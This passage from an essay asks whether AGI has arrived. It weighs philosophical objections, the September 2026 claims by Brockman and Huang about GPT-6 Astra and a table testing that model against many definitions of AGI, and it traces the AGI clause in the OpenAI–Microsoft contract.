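Some replies reject the inference from behaviour to intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, uses an old thought experiment about a look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. It would do whatever a person can do at a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that the source of the behaviour matters. We credit people with intelligence partly because we know they have human brains and aren't secretly using a phone. We know that engineers built a chatbot, so the same answers from it are weaker evidence of intelligence.

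The thought experiment does show that behaviour can't define intelligence in Maudlin's sense, though Legg and Hutter would disagree, since they were willing to give such a table a high score. The thought experiment is much less useful as an account of real machines. For a conversation of only 100 tokens, each of which could be any of 50,000, the table would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries, and the visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin fairly considers the size irrelevant to the conceptual point. But a system that fits in a data centre and answers new questions must be using a more compact method than a lookup table, and people disagree about whether to call that intelligence.

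Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that intelligence is the only explanation we have for human behaviour because we don't fully understand how brains produce thought. Engineers designed language models to predict tokens, and Vannacci considers that mechanism enough to explain what the models do. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain.

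One problem with this standard is that people would fail it too if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Knowing how engineers trained a model is also far from knowing how it solved a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of the comment's four authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, raises a more basic objection. He thinks the comment's definition is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are just the ones that need intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. In his view, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He argues that computers only process symbols by their physical form,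 so they simulate intelligence as stage magicians simulate magic, and no improvement in the simulation would make it real intelligence.

If Feser is right, no test result could count in favour of AGI. One of his readers asked whether the argument identifies anything a computer will never be able to do, and the post names no such task. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do or learn, so a perfect simulation would satisfy them. Feser's objection therefore matters much more to whether machines think than to whether they can take over a job or prove a theorem.

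### Is it a good question?

Others doubt that the question has one answer. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* comment, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and not in another. Psychologists' measurements only partly support this, because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. In machines, the abilities are much less closely linked. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories.

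A commenter at Leiter Reports asks what exactly people are calling intelligent. People are naturally separate from one another, but a company decides where one model ends and the next begins, and thousands of copies may be running at once. This is a practical problem for the ARC results. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's adapter, so we have to decide whether we are testing the model alone or the model with its usual software.

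Another commenter there objects that machines have far more resources than the people they are compared with. He argues that we excuse a machine for not matching specialists in every subject because no person could, even though no person has its memory or electricity supply. He proposes comparing a machine with a person who uses the same energy and space. Otherwise, he says, we are like someone who fires a projectile from a cannon, compares its path with a bird's and announces that we have achieved flight. Wang's definition of intelligence would support him. An employer choosing between a person and a machine would care about the cost, but probably not about whether the machine had an unfair advantage.

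### The claims of September 2026

By 2026 the claim had spread from researchers to the companies that sell the technology. In the spring, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he was 70 to 80 per cent of the way to AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. When he launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he suggested that people might look back on it as the moment AGI was created. According to AGI Society, he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

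Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were on the way.

Huang had made similar claims before. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, but he meant an agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. In August, according to Xataka's *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra*, he told investors that AI had reached AGI "for many tasks", which is an odd qualification because "general" implies breadth. Xataka adds that Satya Nadella of Microsoft thought AGI was still far away and that Amodei expected it to take a few more years.

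Two people who helped give the field its name and early direction weren't persuaded either. Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach thought a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people after reading far less.

Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested and a step change in how efficiently models learn. But the foundation repeated its warning that a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.

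### Comparing Astra with proposed tests

A week after the launch, AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or a test. It compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Some scores are very high, such as 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Others reflect rapid progress but are still far from perfect. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the first models its creators tried in 2025 got between 2 and 14 per cent right, while Astra got 57.2 per cent using tools.

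Many of the proposed tests had no result for Astra itself. The comparison uses results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Other tests require a body, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee.

The comparison also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage as the basis for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. In shortened form, an AI should be able to:

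- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- read a new novel and answer questions about the characters' motives
- write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- turn a plain description into more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
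- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. On 6 September, Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI.

That was probably a little low even then, and the autumn's results have raised the count. Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours, which is good evidence for the last task. Its ARC scores are some evidence for the video-game task, though commercial games are far more complicated. The proofs of October and November are the best evidence for a prize-worthy discovery, but they came from other models, and the Riemann proof depended on a mathematician's idea. For legal briefs, the only evidence in OpenAI's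 announcement is praise from Harvey, a company that sells legal AI.

If judges decided that no machine had written a book or a screenplay of prize-winning quality, a system would have to succeed at all eight of the other tasks. Few novelists or screenwriters reach that standard, so the bet requires more than ordinary human ability in some respects, but it requires less in others, since none of the ten tasks involves remembering last month's work or keeping a job.

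### One system against every definition

The table applies the definitions from the earlier sections to GPT-6 Astra, the model that the September claims were mainly about. Several of the answers involve judgement.

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: competence at a wide range of language tasks, including new ones | Yes | It follows new instructions in almost any subject |
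| Chen and colleagues: almost all cognitive tasks people can do | Yes, as they apply it | They accepted weaker models |
| Turing: success in the imitation game | Probably | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 1 | Yes | ChatGPT met it in 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 2: better than half of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks | Possibly | Strong on many tests, but nobody has fixed the tasks or the pass mark |
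| Goertzel and Pennachin: self-control, varied problems, learning new ones | Partly | It learns new games but depends on people for its goals |
| Gubrud: able to replace a human mind in almost any operation | No evidence that it does | It often fails at long or loosely specified work |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No evidence that it does | It failed most of AutomationBench |
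| Nilsson: doing people's jobs acceptably | No | Many jobs need a body or months of experience |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 per cent across ten domains | Almost certainly not | Notes don't count as long-term memory |
| Burnell and colleagues: a profile without significant weaknesses | Unknown | No profile exists |
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments | No answer | Nobody can calculate the score, and it has no pass mark |
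| Wang: adapting with limited knowledge and resources | Partly | It adapts, but uses a great deal of computing |
| Chollet: learning new skills as efficiently as people | Good evidence, but no proof | It needed few moves, but its training is secret |
| Bennett: adapting as generally as a human scientist | No evidence that it does | Its successes are mainly on a computer and easy to check |
| Hassabis: any cognitive task people can do | No | It doesn't keep learning after release |
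| Goldfeder and colleagues: able to surpass people at everything they do | No evidence that it can | This includes physical skills |
| Yampolskiy: learning anything that another agent can learn | No | Probably nothing could |

GPT-6 Astra is a general system and meets the modest definitions of AGI. It doesn't meet the definitions that require the full range of a competent adult's mental work, or at least nobody has shown that it does. These stricter definitions are closer to what most people mean when they ask whether AGI has arrived, so the best short answer is "not yet".

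The evidence for that answer comes mostly from how models perform ordinary work. Astra completed less than half of a set of business workflows, although its training had prepared it for such work. Its successors also fall short, since none of the six leading models that Hong tried met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

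The evidence on the other side is also strong. Systems of this generation learn unfamiliar games quickly and have solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades without success, so they do more than repeat what people have taught them.

Nobody has published a score for Astra on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains or compared Astra with a representative sample of adults, as Burnell and colleagues propose. Outsiders don't know how many ARC-like games Astra was trained on. And no test in the table measures whether a system gets better at a job over months.

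### Why people disagree more as AI improves

Better systems have intensified the argument over whether AGI has arrived. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared this to driving towards a region with vague boundaries. Suppose some friends leave London for the Scottish Highlands. At Birmingham they all agree that they haven't arrived. Near Perth, one of them says they have, because she can see mountains, while another wants to wait until Inverness. They all know where the car is, but they disagree about where the Highlands begin, which didn't matter at Birmingham.

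The same thing happens whenever people use different thresholds. Five people might call a system AGI when it reaches 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points on some scale, respectively. At 30 points they all say no. At 75, three say yes and two say no, although nobody has changed their threshold. At 95 they all say yes. If Irving's comparison is right, the argument should fade once systems are well past the stricter definitions.

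Another complication is that AI abilities improve at different rates. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has said that the best models can solve complex mathematical problems and still struggle with some very simple ones. So whether people think AGI has arrived depends on which abilities they care about most.

The boundary can also move. Musser describes how AI researchers used to redraw it after each success, such as a victory at chess, so that machines still fell short. He thinks the leading companies are now trying to erase it. Both practices make it hard to tell whether a new claim reflects a change in the machines or in the definition.

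### Is AGI a marketing term?

TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* calls AGI an investment buzzword and notes that Huang used his announcement to promote Nvidia's processors. Shortly before, he had said that AGI didn't matter. *Turing cycles* argues that people needed the term "AGI" only because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover every kind of machine learning.

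The term "artificial general intelligence" predates its commercial use. Gubrud used it in 1997 in a paper about arms races, and Goertzel's circle adopted it around 2002, when talk of thinking machines was more likely to damage a career than to attract investors. Since companies took it up, it has helped to steer trillions of dollars, according to Musser.

The charge is much fairer when applied to how executives use the word now. Huang sells the hardware that a race to AGI requires, and Brockman was launching a product. Neither offered a definition that would let anyone check the claim, and the one Huang gave in March was so modest that it excluded most of what a company does. Chen and colleagues also think industry leaders distort the question, but by demanding too much, such as perfect reliability or profitability, which we don't demand of people before we call them intelligent.

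A speaker's interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't make a claim false. Amodei sells models that compete with Astra and could have claimed that AGI had arrived, but he said it was still some years off. Marcus also has a position to defend, since he has argued for decades that the industry's methods won't be enough. The ARC Prize Foundation's refusal carries more weight than any of these views, because it published Astra's record score along with its reasons for not calling the model an AGI.

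### The contract that depended on the word

For almost seven years, a declaration of AGI could have changed the terms of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, so that Microsoft's commercial rights would end when AGI arrived. This was meant to keep the most powerful technology under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit board.

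The charter's definition was too vague for a contract worth billions. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises a report that the companies had added a requirement that OpenAI's systems be able to generate the maximum returns due to its early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so it would have struggled for years to show that it had AGI in the contractual sense, whatever its models could do.

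In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The terms published by Microsoft (2025) show how much then depended on the panel:

| Right or payment | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface | When AGI arrived |
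| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | In 2032, whether or not AGI had arrived |

OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. A panel could have made the decision instead of the two companies, but it would still have needed a definition. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the procedure hadn't changed, but they didn't publish the definition.

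OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the arrangement two months later. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's wish to sell through Amazon's cloud service. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), the new terms remove the panel and any formal duty to announce AGI.

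Brockman's remark in September therefore had no consequences for OpenAI under the contract. A year earlier, the same words from the company's president might have started a dispute over billions of dollars. People can now use the term more freely, and each use is less informative.
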